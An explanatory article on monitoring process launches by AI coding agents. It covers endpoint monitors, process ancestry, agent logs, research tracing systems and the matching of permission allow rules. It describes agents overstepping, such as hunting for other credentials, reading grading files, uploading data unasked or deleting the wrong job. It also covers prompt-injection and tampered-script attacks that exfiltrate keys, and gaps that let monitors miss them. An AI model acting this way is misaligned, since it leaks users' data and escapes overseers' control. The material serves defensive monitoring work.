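# Telling malicious process launches from legitimate automation when AI agents run commands

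## What a monitor sees when an agent runs a command

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands and edit files to complete a task. Common examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent starts other programs on the developer's machine to search files, run tests, install packages and compile code. Many of those machines also run an *endpoint monitor*, security software that records process, file and network events and checks them against patterns that suggest an attack. An intruder on the machine does many of the same things as the agent, often under the same user account, so someone has to decide which program starts are part of the developer's task.

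### How one program starts another

A program is a file on disk, and a process is a running copy of it. Nearly every process has a parent, the process that started it, and is called that parent's child. On Linux and macOS, the parent usually copies itself, and the copy then replaces its own contents with the new program. Windows starts the new program in a single call. A *process launch* is the start of a new program by a running one, using either method.

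The record of a launch normally holds the path of the program file, the user account, the parent process, and the arguments, which are the words after the program's name that specify what it should do. When the child process finishes, it returns a number called the exit status to its parent. By convention, zero means success and any other number means failure.

A parent process usually has a parent of its own. The chain from a process back to the program that began the activity is its *process ancestry*, and the chains of many processes together form a tree.

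A shell, such as bash, reads commands as text and starts the programs they name. An interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, reads source code and runs it directly. In both cases the program file is the same trusted file every time, and its behavior depends on the text it receives. A record that Python started is therefore nearly worthless on its own. The defender also needs at least the arguments, and often the contents of the script.

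### A failing test

In a constructed example, a developer named Dana asks an agent to fix a failing test of code that handles dates. The agent runs the test and finds that a library is missing. It installs the library, part of which is C code that needs compiling, then corrects a line in Dana's own code and runs the test again.

```
coding-agent                                   user: dana
├── bash -c "pytest test_dates.py"             exit 1
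│   └── python3 pytest test_dates.py           exit 1
├── bash -c "pip install example-dates"        exit 0
│   └── python3 pip install example-dates      exit 0
│       └── gcc -c dates.c                     exit 0
└── bash -c "pytest test_dates.py"             exit 0
    └── python3 pytest test_dates.py           exit 0
```

In this example, pytest runs the tests, pip manages packages and gcc compiles code. Dana typed one sentence, which led to seven process launches below the agent. The process tree doesn't show the correction to her code because the agent wrote the file itself, without starting a program.

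Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, watched three coding agents for the security company Sysdig and found the same loop in each. The agent starts a short-lived shell for a command, collects the output, sends it to the model and waits for the next instruction. One recorded session went through this loop five times in ten seconds.

Which programs the shells start depends heavily on the job, so a short list of "programs that agents run" would not help a defender much. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports on runs of Claude Code with two open-weight models on five sets of benchmark tasks. On data-analytics tasks, a single database tool, dbt, made up a quarter to a half of all shell commands. On general research tasks, curl, a program that sends and fetches data over the network, made up about a quarter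 in three of the four model configurations. No single program stood out in this way on terminal tasks. In one configuration, 65.5% of the commands fell into a remainder category that includes git, pip, npm, make, gcc and many other programs, as well as some parsing errors.

Failed commands are also normal for an agent. On one set of software engineering tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that 31% to 40% of shell calls failed with one model and 7% to 8% with the other. A string of non-zero exits followed by slightly different attempts may be routine for an agent, though from a person it might suggest someone exploring an unfamiliar machine.

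Now the same installation with one launch that nobody asked for:

```
├── bash -c "pip install example-dates"        exit 0
│   └── python3 pip install example-dates      exit 0
│       ├── gcc -c dates.c                     exit 0
│       └── curl [sends Dana's private key     exit 0
│                 to files.example.net]
```

The library installs, the test passes, and Dana has no reason to look further. The agent's log won't help her either, since it has just one entry for the `pip install` command, showing that it succeeded. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) constructs a similar case around a helper script for checking citations. The script uploads the user's private keys, then checks the citations as the task requires. The agent's log contains a single successful call, while the operating system's records show curl opening the key file and connecting to an outside host.

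This example is relatively easy to detect because the incriminating detail appears in the arguments of a separate process launch. Code inside a running interpreter can also read files and open connections, and launch records don't cover those actions, so endpoint monitors record file and network events too.

### Four words for a launch that looks wrong

"Malicious", "unauthorised", "unexpected" and "unusual" describe different properties of a process launch, though people often treat them as degrees of one property. A defender needs different information to establish each.

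A launch is *unusual* if it is rare for the machine, user or parent process. Elastic's *Interactive Shell Launched via Unusual Parent Process in a Container* documents a rule that raises a medium-severity alert when an unusual parent starts an interactive shell inside a container (an isolated environment for running a program). The cause could be an attacker or an engineer investigating a fault. Rarity is even weaker evidence of an attack when agents run commands. Bühler and colleagues gave the same agent and model the same citation task three times. All three runs passed the tests, but the agent launched curl 32 times in one run, because it had decided to try some web searches, and never in the other two.

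A launch is *unexpected* when someone who knows the task would not have predicted it. The compiler in Dana's process tree may be unexpected, although it is harmless and perhaps common on her laptop. To judge whether a launch is unexpected, the defender needs to see what the user asked the agent to do as well as the machine's launch history.

A launch is *unauthorised* if nobody entitled to permit it did so, whatever the motive. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent already had the right data on the local machine but uploaded it, without permission, to a public text-sharing site so that it could cite a web address. No one meant any harm, but a company whose confidential data was uploaded this way would still have a leak.

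Only the term *malicious* implies that someone intends harm, and a malicious launch can be of a kind that happens often. An endpoint monitor's records show how often each kind of launch happens, but not what Dana asked the agent to do, what she or a policy allows, or whether a stranger intends harm.

Google Cloud's threat detection for hosted AI agents reports an "unexpected child shell" along with the parent and child processes, the arguments and the environment variables (settings a process receives when it starts). Google Cloud advises investigators to look for related findings from around the same time, since those might show that the activity was malicious "instead of a failure to follow best practices".

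### Where an unwanted launch comes from

Sometimes the agent has made a mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's, and tried to delete it.

An agent may also understand the goal but go too far in pursuing it, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. One agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. Bühler and colleagues offer a rough measure of how often agents stray. They took 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the tests, and two of the researchers checked the system-level reports for activity unrelated to the task. They found such activity in 16 combinations, or 18%. Unrequested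 network access was the most common kind, and in six cases the agent had read the files used for grading. The 18% is not a rate of wrongdoing, because it counts a combination if any one of its three runs strayed and includes the web searches in the citation task, which were unexpected but did no damage.

The third source is the text an agent reads, such as source files, web pages and error messages. This text arrives through the same channel as the user's instructions, and Hernández and Lo Prete point out that current language models have no robust way to keep the two apart. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in something the agent will read. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AgentSight* with an agent assigned to download and build a C project. The project's introductory file sent the agent to a web page containing a hidden instruction. The agent complied, reading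 the system's list of user accounts and sending it to an outside server with a command disguised as a build step.

A tampered script or dependency can do harm without deceiving the agent. The agent runs a reasonable command, and the harmful launch happens further down, as in Dana's second tree. Finally, an intruder may be using the same machine without involving the agent at all. Agents are still of interest to such an intruder because, as Hernández and Lo Prete note, agents keep access tokens and session data in predictable folders that any process under the same user account can read.

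Process ancestry helps separate some of these cases. An intruder's processes will often sit outside the agent's branch of the tree, and a bad dependency's processes sit beneath the installer. But mistakes, overreach and planted instructions all appear as a shell directly under the agent, running a command the agent chose. Zheng and colleagues point out that, to a general system monitor, an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same as a hijacked one writing an attacker's program. The cause may not matter much for blocking the launch, and Anthropic's view is that the defence is to block the action whichever threat produced it. But the cause matters a great deal afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to correct an instruction, remove a package or search the whole network for an intruder.

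### The shell that should not be there

Before agents, defenders could treat a shell opened by a server program as a sign that an attacker may control the program, since web servers and databases normally have little reason to open one. Aqua Security's *Illegitimate Shell* (2024) documents a rule based on this reasoning. Falco's *Default Rules*, the standard set for an open-source monitor, include a version for databases that fires when a database program starts any program other than itself. According to the accompanying note, this is not supposed to happen and often follows an attack that inserts commands into a database query.

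Falco has a broader rule for shells that start beneath ordinary applications, and its published condition contains twenty "and not" clauses. Each is an *exception*, a condition that stops the rule from firing on activity known to be harmless, such as scheduled jobs, log rotation, monitoring agents and message queues. One exception covers shells started by package managers. This is sensible because installations run small scripts all the time, but it also means the rule won't fire when a tampered package starts a shell during installation. The fix is to keep this exception and add separate rules for what happens beneath the shell, such as a read of a private key or a connection to an unlisted host.

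The shortcut fails for coding agents. It worked because a program's code determined what the program would do, but an agent's behaviour depends on a prompt that changes with every request. Hernández and Lo Prete conclude that agents are closer to interactive users than to conventional programs. Most of a coding agent's work involves opening shells, so a rule that alerts on every shell under the agent fires three times while the agent fixes Dana's test. An exception for everything under the agent silences the rule for both trees.

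### Two ways to be wrong

A defender who wants to control launches before they happen faces the same choice. An *allowlist* is a set of conditions under which a launch proceeds without review or alert. If Dana adds `pip install` to hers, she avoids a prompt for every library, but the allowlist also lets both trees run.

The same problem arises on a *runner*, a machine that runs automated build, test and release tasks, called continuous integration (CI) jobs, whenever someone changes the code. Ordinary jobs repeat the same steps, so a new curl launch should stand out more than on a laptop. But developers now put agents into these jobs too, and there may be nobody at the keyboard to ask.

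Every such rule can produce false positives, where it flags or blocks a harmless launch, and false negatives, where it lets a harmful one pass. Loosening a rule generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Harmless launches so outnumber harmful ones that even a fairly accurate rule can produce mostly false alarms. These take time to review and lead people to stop reading alerts, so someone can miss an attack by carelessly approving a harmful command. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of the permission prompts they saw and paid less attention over time to what they were approving.

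Anthropic responded by handing most of these approvals to a classifier, a second model that checks each action the fixed rules don't settle. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that this became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. A developer like Dana, on one of those plans, may never see a prompt for the install.

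## Recording launches and tracing each to its source

If Dana never sees a prompt for the install, a defender has only two sets of records of what ran. An endpoint monitor can record launches in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which starts every process and controls access to files and the network. The agent also keeps a log of the commands it requested.

### From kernel call to event

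On Linux, the two steps of a launch are separate system calls, or requests to the kernel. `fork` or `clone` copies the parent process, and `execve` loads the new program into the copy.

Many Linux monitors watch these calls through eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. The monitor attaches an eBPF program to a *hook*, a point in the kernel's code that every successful launch passes through. Before accepting the program, the kernel checks that it will finish and use memory safely. Each launch then triggers the program, which copies details such as the process number, the user and the program path into a buffer. An ordinary program outside the kernel empties the buffer, adds details such as the parent's name and passes the event to the detection rules.

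The position of the hook affects what an event means. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that updates its records only after a call succeeds, because a process that tried and failed to open a key file hasn't read it. A defender may still want to know about the failed attempt, but should store it as a different kind of event.

On Windows, the monitor usually installs a kernel driver, as Microsoft's free logging tool Sysmon does. Windows itself can also log a security event, number 4688, for each new process. Microsoft's *4688(S): A new process has been created. (Windows 10)* documents this event. On macOS, Apple's Endpoint Security framework sends launch events to approved monitors, so they don't need to put their own code in the kernel.

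The fields are similar on all three systems. Besides the basic ones, Sysmon's launch event has the program file's hash (a fingerprint of its contents), the working directory, the login session and the parent's own arguments and user, according to EventSentry's *Event ID 1*. For the compiler in Dana's first tree, a constructed record might look like this:

```
time         2026-10-05 09:14:07.412
process      number 48213, unique id P4
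parent       unique id P3
ancestry     P3 (python3), P2 (bash), P1 (coding-agent)
program      /usr/bin/gcc
arguments    gcc, -c, dates.c
directory    /home/dana/dates
user         dana, login session L7
```

The record has two identifiers for the process because the system reuses process numbers. Once this gcc finishes, an unrelated program may get the number 48213. Sysmon also gives each process an identifier that the machine won't reuse. *Process Events* explains that Sysmon includes this identifier in every event about the process. A monitor can then build the ancestry line by looking up P3's record, finding its parent P2, and continuing up the tree.

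Whoever builds the monitor chooses how many generations of ancestors to record for each launch. Wasson (2025), in guidance for a shared event format called OCSF, recommends storing the parent in full and each older ancestor as a short entry, but does not set a number. The number matters with agents because a large build can put half a dozen processes between the agent and a compiler. If the monitor keeps only four ancestors, the compiler's launch record will not include the agent.

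On Windows, the process that requests a launch may not be the one the system treats as the parent. In Wasson's sample event, a program named cuckoo.exe creates PowerShell, a Windows shell, as a child of the desktop program Explorer. This technique has legitimate uses, but a rule that follows only parents would trace PowerShell to Explorer and miss cuckoo.exe. To avoid this, the monitor has to record both the creator and the parent at launch, because the creator's identity isn't available later. For processes that were already running when the monitor started, the creator is unknown and the parent may be gone, so Wasson advises giving them a separate event type.

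### The agent's own log

Claude Code can send its log to a company's central collector if an administrator turns this on. Even then, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the log omits the user's prompts and the text of shell commands unless the administrator enables each of them. With the default settings, the log would record Dana's install as a successful use of the Bash tool, with its duration in seconds. An administrator who relies on this log should also set its destination and exporter centrally, because users' own settings can otherwise turn part of it off.

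With those details enabled, the log contains information that no launch record does. Niemi, writing for Elastic, lists events for the user's prompt, the result of each tool call, and whether a person or an automatic rule approved the call. Every event carries session and prompt identifiers, so an investigator can trace a command back to the prompt Dana typed.

But the log records only the command, not the processes it starts, which is why it missed the stray curl in Dana's second tree. Bühler and colleagues add that because the agent writes the log, it is evidence only to the extent that the agent cooperates. The programs an agent starts may keep their own logs, but Claude Code doesn't pass them its export settings, so those logs won't automatically reach the same collector.

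A defender who has both records still needs to join them. The obvious way is to match the command text and the time, so that the log entry for `pip install example-dates` pairs with the shell that has those words in its arguments. In Dana's session, the agent ran the same pytest command twice, so the defender can tell the two launches apart only by their order or timestamps. When several agents work in parallel on one machine, timestamps may not be enough, and the defender has to tie the session identifier to a particular agent process.

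### Recognising the agent

In the Sysdig session from the previous section, which had five loops in ten seconds, Hernández and Lo Prete counted 64 `execve` events, or about 13 per loop. Each loop ran a single command, so a log of tool calls would have had about five entries.

To attribute those 64 events to an agent, the monitor must first identify the agent's process, which appears differently to the operating system for each of the three products studied. Claude Code is a program bundled with Bun, a JavaScript runtime, and its path depends on how the user installed it. Codex CLI is a standalone program compiled from Rust, with its own path. Gemini CLI is a script that runs in Node.js, so its launch record shows the same `node` program file as every other Node.js application on the machine.

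Hernández and Lo Prete therefore had to write a separate identification for each agent, using installation paths and process ancestry. Their other rules depend on these identifications. For example, one rule alerts when a process outside the agent's own family touches the folder that holds the agent's access tokens. If the identification fails to match the agent, the rule raises a false alert every time the agent reads its own settings, but if it matches all of Node.js, the rule misses token theft by any Node.js program. Identifying the script as well as the interpreter fixes this.

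They also keep a low-priority rule that reports new agent installations, because nobody will have written an identification for an agent they don't know about.

### Matching an alert to an agent

Once the monitor can recognise an agent, it can check whether an alert comes from somewhere beneath one. Elastic (2026) publishes the query for such a rule, *Elastic Defend Alert from GenAI Utility or Descendant*. Suppose that the endpoint monitor has raised an alert on the curl process in Dana's second tree. The rule then works as follows:

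1. It searches process events and alerts for any whose parent has a name on a list of agents, such as `claude`, `codex` or `cursor`. If the parent is Node.js, its command line must contain `openclaw`, `moltbot` or `clawdbot`.
2. It collects the unique identifiers of all those parents into one set. In this case the set contains P1, Dana's agent.
3. It intersects the set with the ancestry of each process that has an alert. The ancestry of curl is P3, P2, P1, so the intersection is P1.
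4. It keeps the alert if the intersection isn't empty, unless the alert came from one of four named rules, most of which already deal specifically with AI tools.

Elastic gives the result its top severity, "critical", and a risk score of 99. A match shows that an agent was upstream of the alert, which is a good reason to look at it soon, but the alert may still be wrong. If the monitor had wrongly flagged gcc, the rule would have promoted that alert too, so noisy alerts need tuning first.

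The name list is the weak part of the rule. It contains words such as `continue`, `bolt` and `llm`, which other programs could also use. The rule may also miss Gemini, because the list has `gemini-cli` but the process may appear as `node` on machines like those Hernández and Lo Prete studied, and the special case for Node.js doesn't include Gemini. A defender who uses the rule should check each entry against the agents actually installed and add conditions on the script path where necessary.

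A search limited to recent events may also miss the agent's identifier if the agent hasn't started anything recently. For example, the agent might start a development server in the morning and nothing after that, and a program launched under that server might trigger an alert at night. A stored list of known agent processes would fix this.

### Adding prompts and files to the record

A process's ancestry can link it to an agent, but not to the request that led to the launch. Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight is designed to identify that request without the agent's help. An agent exchanges messages with its model over an encrypted connection, so AgentSight hooks the library functions that encrypt and decrypt the traffic and records the messages in readable form. It also records the launches, file access and connections of the agent and its descendants, and discards other processes' events inside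 the kernel to keep the volume down.

AgentSight then matches messages to actions by process ancestry, timing and shared text. An action that follows a model response within 100 to 500 milliseconds probably belongs to it. Shared text can be a filename that appears in both the response and the arguments of a system call. A second language model uses the joined record to assess whether the actions fit the task.

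In the test with the hidden instruction on a web page, AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the session a high attack score. This was only one constructed attack, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often harmless sessions score highly. The overhead is better established, because two groups have measured it. Zheng and colleagues found an average slowdown of 2.9% over three development tasks, and Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, found 1.7% to 4.5%. Recording also creates a privacy risk, because the messages can contain source code and passwords, and the company then has another copy to protect.

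Agent-Warden ignores the messages and follows the agent's files. Cui and colleagues attach a mark to the agent's process and spread it by four rules:

- A child process inherits its parent's mark.
- A file gets the mark when a marked process writes to it.
- A process gets the mark when it reads a marked file.
- A parent gets the mark when a marked child exits.

The last rule can create false links, since the parent may not have used anything the child produced. Cui and colleagues accept some of these errors so that they don't lose track of very short-lived processes.

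In their test, a script wrote and renamed a file, and then an unrelated program outside the agent's process tree read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs for each combination of two ways of storing the marks and two types of processor. Langfuse, a tool that logs events inside the agent's application, could not trace the chain past the file. The slowdown was between 0.2% and 3.5%. But all 120 runs repeated the same scenario, so they show that the mechanism is dependable but give little indication of how many innocent files and processes would be marked on a busy laptop. The marks are also kept in memory and lost when the machine restarts, so Cui and colleagues suggest storing them on disk.

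AgentSpy takes a simpler approach, and it is the only one of the three systems tested for false alarms. Bühler and colleagues run the agent in a disposable virtual machine and record it from the system side. They check security using Falco with their own rules, which cover reads of credentials, changes outside the project folder, suspicious programs or gains in privilege, and connections to unlisted hosts. AgentSpy doesn't use a second model, and each alert includes the rule and the process that triggered it.

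The AgentSpy tests covered five kinds of attack hidden in scripts supplied to the agent, with five runs of each, plus 25 runs without the instruction to use the script. The agent carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of them. It raised no alert in the other 32 runs. This is encouraging, but 32 runs without a false alert are still compatible with a false positive rate of about 9% per run, and the runs came from only five tasks.

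In all four misses, the script added an attacker's address to the project's git settings, which would do harm only when someone later sent code there. The change stayed inside the project folder, where AgentSpy permits all writes because agents make so many of them. Bühler and colleagues suggest a rule for new git addresses in tasks that have no reason to add one, which keeps false alarms low without leaving the whole folder unwatched.

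They found no significant slowdown from monitoring in 12 comparisons, and the median run was faster with monitoring in eight of them. However, with ten runs per condition, the test could detect only large effects. An agent's running time varies so much that a slowdown of a few percent would be hard to see.

### Where the chain breaks

Ancestry works as long as each piece of work starts beneath the one before it. This often isn't the case.

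Suppose an agent writes a scheduled task and exits. An hour later the system's scheduler runs the task, and the new process has the scheduler as its parent. Bao and colleagues point out that AgentSight would miss this launch for two reasons: its filter discards the scheduler's events, and the delay is far longer than its time window. The filter in effect exempts every process outside the agent's tree from monitoring.

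Their own system, AgentLoupe, labels each exchange with the model and passes the label on to processes, files and network connections, much as Agent-Warden does with its mark. The scheduler picks up the label when it opens the file, so the launch can be traced to a specific request. Because labels can spread across much of the machine, AgentLoupe starts a new one with each independent prompt and records its link to the old one. It slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0% and traced both of the delayed attacks that Bao and colleagues constructed. They haven't measured how often the labels are wrong. Ordinary file events help a good deal if a defender has no such system. If the monitor recorded which process wrote the schedule, someone can link the launch to that process by hand.

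A background service that accepts requests, such as a build server, causes the same loss. Wasson advises recording the communication between the two processes as one event and the launch as another.

Containers often involve a service of this kind. When an agent asks the container service to run something, the service starts the processes, so they don't appear beneath the agent. The defender therefore needs to record the container's identifier and the request that created it. Alternatively, the defender can put the whole agent session inside one container. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, gave each session its own container and its own recorder, so that every event in a log had to come from that session. In a test of 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events appeared in the wrong log.

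They leave three situations to future work, all of which could easily occur on an ordinary developer's laptop: agents started without any such wrapper on a shared machine, agents already running when the recorder starts, and agents inside code editors or desktop applications.

When an agent runs a command over SSH, the local process tree ends at the SSH client, and a new tree begins on the remote machine with the login service. Matching the addresses, ports and times in both machines' connection records can link the two trees, but passing an identifier along with the work is more reliable. Anthropic's kit for building applications on Claude Code does this locally by passing the calling application's trace identifier to the agent, so that the application's and the agent's records form one trace. A CI service can do something similar by recording which step of a job was running.

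Finally, code inside an interpreter may not launch any new processes. In one of the citation runs from AgentSpy, the agent ran a short Python script that looked up seven titles. The agent's log shows one action, while the system-level record shows 35 connections to Crossref, a registry of academic publications. File and network events supply this missing detail if they carry the same unique process identifier as the launch. They don't show what the code computed, so the script's text, or at least its hash, is also worth keeping.

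### What to keep for each launch

All this produces a lot of data, about 3,500 events per session on average in King and colleagues' study. On the system-call measures that were most useful for detecting attacks, their median harmless session looked the same as their median malicious one, and the differences were in the extremes. A defender who keeps only averages is likely to lose those differences, and can't go back to see what a particular command did.

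The minimum for the later steps is one record per launch with these fields:

| Field | Why a defender needs it |
|---|---|
| Start time, end time and exit status | To put launches in order and match them to the agent's log |
| Machine and container identifiers | To keep activity on different machines and in different containers apart |
| Unique identifiers of the process and its parent, and of the creator on Windows | To follow the chain after process numbers repeat, and to attach file and network events |
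| Ancestry, back to the agent if there is one | To apply a rule to everything beneath an agent |
| Program path and file hash | To notice when a familiar path holds a different program |
| Full arguments and working directory | To judge the command, including which file a name like `dates.c` refers to |
| User account and login session | To separate one person's activity from another's |
| Agent session and prompt identifiers | To find the request and any approval behind the launch |

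The kernel can't supply the identifiers in the last row, so the collector has to add them by joining the launch to the agent's log.

Arguments are the most sensitive field because people and agents both put passwords in commands. Elastic's *Process fields* allows filtering them for this reason. It is better to mask the secret values and keep the program names, file paths and hosts than to remove the arguments completely.

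## Writing allow rules for known automation

After a week or two of such records, most of the processes an agent launches look familiar. Dana's agent runs the same tests many times a day, and nobody learns much from reviewing each run. An *allow rule*, a single entry in an allowlist, would save her that work. The number of attacks she would miss as a result depends on what else the rule matches.

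A defender can put an allow rule in the agent's own rules or in the operating system's application control. The agent's rules apply to the command the model requests, before any shell starts. Application control applies to every program start, including those further down the process tree. When Dana allows `pip install` in her agent, the agent's rules don't apply to any gcc or curl process that starts under it.

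### Lists of approved programs

Application control is the much older of the two. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described it in 2015 in Special Publication 800-167, a guide to what it called application whitelisting. An organisation lists authorised applications and components, and the control software blocks everything else from running. The software can identify a program by its path, name, size, digital signature or hash. NIST advised against relying on path, name or size alone unless strict permissions protected the files, and preferred signatures combined with hashes.

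A list of approved programs works well on a machine where each program does a predictable job. On Dana's laptop, the list would include bash, Python, gcc and curl, and both of her process trees consist entirely of these programs. The list would still stop an unknown program that a tampered package brought in. But it can't distinguish the install that sends away her private key from the one that doesn't, so a rule for an agent has to consider the command as well as the program.

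### Which rule wins

Agents also have *deny rules*, which block a launch even if something else permits it, and many have *ask rules*, which make the agent ask the user every time. Two rules can match the same command, so the order in which the agent checks them matters. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. According to Anthropic, a more specific rule gets no priority, so if an administrator denies `aws *`, a developer can't restore `aws s3 ls` with an allow rule.

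Codex gets the same result by collecting every matching rule and applying the strictest decision, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, uses the last matching rule instead, according to its *Permissions*. Broad rules therefore have to come first, with exceptions after them.

Copying rules from one agent to another can change what they permit. Suppose a team allows `git *` but wants a prompt before `git push *`. Claude Code and Codex will ask before a push. OpenCode will ask only if the push rule comes after the broad one. Docker documents an agent that checks allow rules before ask rules, so it would push without asking unless the team narrowed the allow rule.

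If no rule matches, Claude Code in manual mode asks the user before running any command outside a built-in set of read-only commands such as `ls` and `grep`. In auto mode, the classifier decides. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found that Codex now has a similar step, in which a separate model session reviews commands that would otherwise need approval.

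OpenCode also prompts the user when no rule matches, but its default policy begins with a rule that allows everything, so this rarely happens until someone changes the policy. In July, Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode prompted the user before accessing files outside the project. According to its current documentation, it now allows such access without a prompt. Anyone relying on a default should check it again after each upgrade.

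In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) argues that an agent should decide what to refuse before it consults any mode, classifier or person. His own agent failed to do this when he tested it. He warns that an old "always allow" can outrank a newer deny rule. A defender can test for this by writing both rules for a harmless command and seeing which one takes effect.

### How agents compare commands

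Claude Code compares the text of each command with the text of its allow rules. A rule without an asterisk matches one exact command, and an asterisk stands for any text, including spaces. The rule `git log *` covers viewing the project's history, while `git *` covers every git command. The space before the asterisk matters because `ls *` matches only the program `ls`, while `ls*` also matches a different program, `lsof`.

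Codex compares lists of words, so that particular mistake can't happen. Each rule is a prefix, and a command must begin with the same words in the same order. In OpenAI's example, a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, doesn't match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`. The second command does the same job with an option in a different place, so the user gets a needless prompt.

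Agents often join commands, as in `pytest test_dates.py && git push`. All three agents split such a line and check each part, because otherwise a prefix rule for pytest would also approve whatever came after it. They differ in how they handle lines that are harder to parse. If a line contains variables, redirections, wildcards or loops, Codex treats the whole script as one call to bash, so a rule for pytest no longer matches. OpenCode parses the command with a shell grammar and returns an error if it can't analyse the result safely. Both approaches may delay harmless work, but they prevent the agent from approving a command it couldn't analyse.

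Joshi recommends a strict reading of commands for allow rules and a looser one for deny rules. An allow rule has to read a command exactly as the shell will, while a deny rule has to recognise anything that might be dangerous. Claude Code takes this approach with commands that begin by setting environment variables. Its deny rules match regardless of which variables are set, while its allow rules ignore only a few that are known to be safe.

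When Claude Code checks a command against allow rules, it ignores a few simple programs that run other programs. A rule for `npm test *` therefore also covers `timeout 30 npm test`, which stops the tests after 30 seconds. Claude Code doesn't ignore tools that set up a development environment, so a rule for `devbox run *` covers any command inside that environment, including one that deletes the project. Writing a separate rule for each inner command, such as `devbox run npm test`, avoids this.

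Rules about arguments are fragile too. In Anthropic's example, a rule meant to limit curl to GitHub addresses fails to match when the address begins with `https` instead of `http`. A more serious problem is that deny rules on command text cover only the usual way of writing a command, and Anthropic says they are not a security boundary. It recommends a sandbox for restrictions that must hold, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach however the command is written.

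### How many words identify a command

Most people create these rules by clicking a button such as "always allow", and the agent decides how much the approval covers. Saving the exact command would prompt the user again as soon as a filename changed, but saving only the program's name would let one approval of `git status` cover every git command.

OpenCode makes this choice with a table of about 130 entries, each giving the number of words that identify a command. A function finds the longest entry that matches the start of the command and keeps the number of words it gives. For `npm run test -- --watch`, the longest match is `npm run` with the number 3, so the function keeps `npm run test`. The saved rule ends in a wildcard, so later runs with other options don't cause a prompt.

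These examples apply the function and table that OpenCode first published:

| Command the user approves | Matching entry | Words kept | What a rule on those words covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git status --short` | `git`: 2 | `git status` | Any status check |
| `npm run test -- --watch` | `npm run`: 3 | `npm run test` | The project's test script with any options |
| `pip install example-dates` | `pip`: 2 | `pip install` | Installing any package |
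| `rm old.log` | `rm`: 1 | `rm` | Deleting any file |
| `python -m venv env` | `python`: 2 | `python -m` | Running any installed Python module |

The first two rules are about as broad as a user would expect, but the others are much broader. Someone who approves deleting one log file probably doesn't mean to approve every later deletion.

A comment in the code contains the prompt given to a language model to generate the table. The prompt asked for the "human-understandable command". That is a reasonable way to make a readable label, but it ignores how much damage a command can do, so `ls` and `rm` both get the number 1.

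Another problem is that some programs, including Dana's pytest, are missing from the table. In the first version, the function kept the entire command for an unlisted program, but the test published with it expected only the first word. Keeping the entire command would limit Dana's approval to one test file, while keeping only the first word would extend it to every use of pytest. The difference would matter more for curl, which is also missing. To see what the installed version does, a defender should approve a harmless unlisted command and look at the rule it saves.

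OpenCode advises users to review broad approvals and remove those they no longer need. Saved approvals never override a deny rule in the configuration, so a team can also deny commands it never wants an agent to run.

Where the agent stores an approval also affects where it applies. Claude Code and OpenCode save it for the current project. Codex saves it in the user's own settings, so a command that Dana approves for a small experiment also runs without a prompt in her employer's main project. Joshi adds that the user should see what an approval covers before saving it, and that the agent should not be able to write to the file that holds it.

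### What else a rule can depend on

An agent's rules mostly depend on the command text. An operating system or endpoint monitor can use the other fields in a launch record too. Each field has its own cost in upkeep and leaves something uncovered:

| Rule depends on | Upkeep | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Program path | Low, unless tools move | Any file at that path, so users must not be able to replace it |
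| File hash | High, because every update changes the hash | One version of the program, with any arguments |
| Signer | Low, because updates keep the same signer | Everything from that publisher, including old versions with known flaws |
| Arguments | High, because agents vary options and their order | The intended task, if the pattern has no wide wildcard |
| Working directory | Low, with one entry per project | Anything started there, even if it touches files elsewhere |
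| User account | Low | Everything the user does, and usually everything the agent does |
| Parent or older ancestor | Medium, because agents and tools change how they start programs | Everything beneath it, including a tampered dependency |
| CI job | Medium, because the job's steps change | Everything the job starts, including code from a proposed change |

Combining fields in an allow rule usually works better than relying on the strictest one. Suppose the endpoint monitor keeps raising alerts about the compiler in Dana's install. An exception for every process descended from pip would silence them, but it would also silence any alert about the curl command that sends away her key. An exception for `/usr/bin/gcc` when it descends from pip and runs in Dana's project folder silences the same false alarms without affecting the curl alert. It may need an update when the project moves or uses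 another compiler, but that takes a minute and happens rarely.

An allow rule based on an interpreter's file hash matches only one version of the interpreter, but it doesn't limit which scripts that version runs. A rule for Python, for example, would need a new hash after every Python update and would still allow any Python script. Hashing each script would limit what runs, but an agent may write several new scripts in an hour, and each would need its own hash.

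### Rules for whole interpreters

Many users avoid this work by allowing the interpreter with any arguments. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for whole interpreters, such as `python:*` or `node:*`, where `:*` is another way to write a wildcard. Use of allow rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

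Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one, and in the second, about half did. The figures appeared in an announcement promoting auto mode over manual approval, so Anthropic had a reason to show how loosely people use rules. Still, the figures describe what people have in their settings files, which is better evidence than what people say they do.

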